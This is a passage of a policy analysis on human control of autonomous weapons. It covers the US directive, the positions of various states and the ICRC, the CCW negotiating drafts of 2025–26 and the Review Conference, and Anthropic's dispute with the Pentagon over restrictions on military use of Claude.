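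The directive is fairly specific as an engineering standard, but its main rule sets no minimum, and the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Because the directive is only a policy, the department can change any of its requirements without a vote in Congress. The requirements described here are from the 2023 version, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered to be updated within 90 days.

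### What other governments and campaigners want

Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a September 2026 statement in which Russia's delegate called human control important but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. He said that existing law already applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. But if every state sets its own standard, no other state has grounds to object to how that standard is applied. Russia could, for example, describe the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia as under human control because somebody had chosen where to send it.

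China has supported a ban since 2018, but only on a very narrow category of weapons. Its position paper that year lists five features of the weapons that should concern states: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. In 2022 China distinguished these "unacceptable" weapons from acceptable ones that people can suspend at any time. It drew the line there because, in its view, a broader ban would also cover technology with legitimate uses. By this standard, a working stop control does much to make a weapon acceptable, even if nobody has time to use it.

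The United Kingdom opposes weapons that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase from its 2022 policy. It does not want to require live supervision of every weapon, because a ship may have to fire at very fast missiles before its crew can react. In September 2026 British diplomats wanted further talks to stay within the CCW, where lawyers, soldiers and engineers take part.

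Turkey accepted the September 2026 report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that references to control must not mean constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey has not joined the First Additional Protocol and doesn't want a Geneva text to bind it to that treaty's rules indirectly. Turkey, which makes autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, also said that nothing in the report should restrict research or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

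The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or have people as their target profile. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because a weapon might otherwise attack, for example, a civilian bus that soldiers had used but already left.

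The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat situations in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects police forces, criminals and armed groups to get hold of the weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December 2026, makes the case again.

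Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and meaningful human control over the rest. It argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can really be accountable for a weapon that nobody really controls. The statement also supports a paragraph of the Geneva draft that called for understandable interfaces and trained operators.

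### Strong control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a default rule that people choose every target unless states have agreed on an exception. This lies between a ban and a standard that each state applies for itself. They argue that a human controller catches malfunctions that would otherwise harm civilians, can be held responsible if something goes wrong, and ensures that a moral agent makes the decision to kill.

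The exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini have in mind closely resemble the American exemption for defending ships, bases and crewed vehicles. But American officials may approve any other autonomous weapon after a review, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would never accept a weapon that nobody supervises. The table applies some of these standards to three cases.

| Standard | Automatic ship's gun with a sailor watching | Drone out of contact, looking for radars | Drone out of contact, looking for soldiers |
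|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Yes, without senior review | Yes, if senior officials approve | Yes, if senior officials approve |
| China's narrow ban | Yes | Yes, unless it also learns and kills indiscriminately | Yes, unless it also learns and kills indiscriminately |
| ICRC | Yes, within limits | Possibly, within limits | No |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Yes, as an agreed exception | No | No |

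They all permit the gun, so the dispute is mostly about weapons that travel away from their operators. In the radar column, Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter than the Red Cross in one respect. Their rule would exclude the Harpy, which has been used to hunt radars for decades, even over a stretch of desert that planners had just searched. That seems too strict if the flight is short and the target is military by nature.

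States would also have to agree on the list of exceptions, and each would try to add the weapons it already owns. A strong default still helps, because a government that wants an exception has to explain publicly why the weapon needs one, whereas under the American directive that discussion happens inside the Pentagon.

### What the December 2025 draft asked for

The Geneva group's December 2025 draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS text, came closest to a common standard for supervision. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should provide understandable interfaces, reduce automation bias as much as possible and train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do. They should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon makes by itself, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time.

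Several of these measures were weaker than they sound. The draft said that interfaces "should" be understandable but did not specify to whom, whereas the American directive requires them to be understandable to trained operators. The draft also asked for timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or self-disabling mechanism. A drone with no radio that disabled itself after an hour would have met that condition without giving anyone a way to stop a mistaken attack.

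Even so, the draft covered most of what goes wrong in supervision. The concerns behind it also arise in the Patriot shootdowns and the case of the school in Minab.

### What changed by September 2026

The text grew stronger in some respects during the first half of 2026 before delegations cut it back. Requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable were not in the December draft but appeared in the June and July drafts. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21, compares the June draft with the final report and finds that the final report omits all four words.

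The table combines that comparison with the ICRC's description of the July draft and the chair's remarks in September.

| Subject | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Present | Present | Absent |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable operation | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Use only against military objects | Present | Gone by July | Absent |
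| Limit on the number of attacks | Present | Present | Absent |
| No major change to the mission without a human | Present | Present | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| No making or buying of weapons that cannot comply with the law | Present | Present | Absent |
| Main phrase | Human judgement and control | Human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |

It is not certain that the clause on changing the mission was cut. On the afternoon before the group adopted the report, Turkey's delegate still referred to a paragraph on "mission parameters" and gave Turkey's interpretation of it. Negotiators may have cut that paragraph in the evening. Hankyoreh 21 worked from the published report, so its account is probably right, but a weaker version of the clause could have survived in different words.

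Neither list of reported deletions includes understandable interfaces, automation bias or timely deactivation. When the chair presented the report a week later, the presentation described a broad range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life. So at least some of the December measures on supervision probably survived. Human Rights Watch (2026) interprets a late paper from the chair as still including the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon.

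A smaller edit directly affects operators. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. On 3 September the chair told the United Nations meeting that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised text would ask states to ensure only that the weapon "can be understood". This is more realistic, because no government can guarantee that an operator understands a weapon, but it shifts the emphasis from the crew to the equipment. A Patriot battery with an excellent manual could meet the new wording even if its crew had never practised recognising a false alarm.

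*The Washington Post* reported in September that American and Russian diplomats had also removed a duty to take account of ethics and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The December draft included the duty to consider ethics but no requirement to verify each target, at least in those words. The nearest clause called for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Either a later draft was more explicit or the newspaper's sources were paraphrasing that clause. If they were paraphrasing, the deletion matters less than it sounds, because the clause would have let a person make the assessment before launch and for a whole category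 of targets.

The general requirement of control and human judgement remained, along with legal reviews of new weapons and the principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Writing on EJIL: Talk!, Sari called the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough despite its unresolved questions. He also noted that its broad definition might require states to review software as part of an autonomous weapon even if the software only feeds the weapon information. That could bring some target-recommendation systems under legal review, though it isn't clear that anyone intended this.

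### The arguments over the deleted words

Delegates gave several reasons for the cuts. Russia, India and Israel said that words such as "traceable" and "explainable" had no agreed meaning. A representative of the University of Nottingham answered with definitions familiar in robotics, under which a weapon is traceable if people can record and reconstruct its inputs, outputs and actions. Turkey objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that it was not asking for that.

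Pakistan's reply is a good one, because predictability comes in degrees, as reliability does for any weapon, and testers can measure it. If the United States did help to remove the terms, the objection that they are vague is also hard to reconcile with American practice. The Pentagon adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as principles for its own use of AI in 2020 and later wrote them into Directive 3000.09. But a government may be willing to follow a principle and still be unwilling to let other governments judge whether it has.

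The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects raised a more serious legal question, which was whether existing law already forbids using them. Israel argued that the law requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment of the expected harm from the information available, but does not forbid them to use a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee. The United States objected that the clause repeated another, which allows states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria said the clause had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

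Israel is right that the law judges attackers by what they could reasonably have known. But the First Additional Protocol also forbids attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined that protocol, which may explain why they didn't want its rule in the text. The American objection is weaker, because if the clause only repeated existing duties, keeping it would have done no harm and would have reminded commanders of the duty that autonomous weapons make hardest to meet.

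Delegates also debated word order at length. Under a definition Pakistan offered in 2025, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means the ability to carry out that judgement, for example by starting, changing or stopping an attack. In "human judgement and control", "human" seems to cover both nouns, but in "control and human judgement" it covers only judgement, so a government might argue that software can supply the control. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both words. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Greece also preferred the old order, "human judgement and control", but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that people exercise the control.

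A court would probably read the phrase as Greece does. But the change makes it slightly easier for a state to argue that a machine's internal limits count as control. Those limits sometimes fail, which is why the sailor is beside the gun.

Responsibility for the cuts to the draft extends beyond the United States and Russia. *The Washington Post* described about 15 hours of pressure from American and Russian teams of some ten lawyers each, but Israel, India and Turkey also spoke against parts of the text. The chair cut the paragraph on making and buying unlawful weapons, reasoning that "shall" sounded too much like treaty language to some delegations and that "should" would weaken states' existing duties. The consensus rule also contributed, because any of the 128 parties can insist on a deletion and the others must then choose between a weaker text and none.

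### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a Review Conference about every five years, and supporters of a treaty had treated the one in November 2026 as their best chance. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. During the conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. That is a broader criterion than the one used in August, so the higher count doesn't show that governments changed their positions.

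Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted states to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian*. They argued mainly that existing law was not written for machines that choose targets. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough.

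The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the Group of Governmental Experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting is finished whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

This is a modest advance. The group previously had to formulate "elements" of an instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. But the new task, like the earlier one, leaves the legal form open, and the United States or Russia could still block a binding protocol in 2028. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler,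 2026) gives a description that fits most of the evidence.

*The Guardian* pointed out that the CCW has produced no new rules on weapons in 30 years. Its 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions, but mainly with clearing them up after a war. Given this record, the seven states may well look for another forum. Governments frustrated with the CCW have gone outside it before, negotiating treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 in forums where no single country had a veto.

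The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and Russia has said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty without them could still influence what their allies buy and what manufacturers can sell. But countries might leave it if they felt threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty since 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. Supporters of a treaty therefore have to choose between weak rules that might cover the main military powers and stronger rules that probably would not.

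### Statements by the United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in the same month. In its account of the talks, China called for AI to remain "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

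Being "involved" could mean approving each target or only launching a drone that nobody can recall. Directive 3000.09 and China's position since 2018 already satisfy the second, weaker meaning. Xi and President Biden made a much clearer commitment earlier, in November 2024, when they agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement specifies the decision and leaves little doubt about who has to make it.

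### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, an AI company, has also tried to set a limit by barring customers from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two restrictions. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves.

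The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies already govern such weapons, and that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing up to six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously applied mainly to firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

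Anthropic's restriction went further than American policy, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons. The restriction did not cover recommending targets for people to approve, which the US military reportedly used Claude to do in Iran. It would therefore not have protected the school in Minab, where people made the final decision.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the terms OpenAI published, the military may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control. The department's 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgement but doesn't require a person to control each attack, so the clause may exclude very little. The Pentagon could narrow it further by revising the directive.

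The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights. But Amodei's claim about reliability is technical, and a model's makers may know more about its failures than the officers who use it. The directive's senior review is supposed to bring that knowledge to the people who approve a weapon. If a contract only repeats the directive, it gives the supplier no way to insist that those people consider what the supplier knows.
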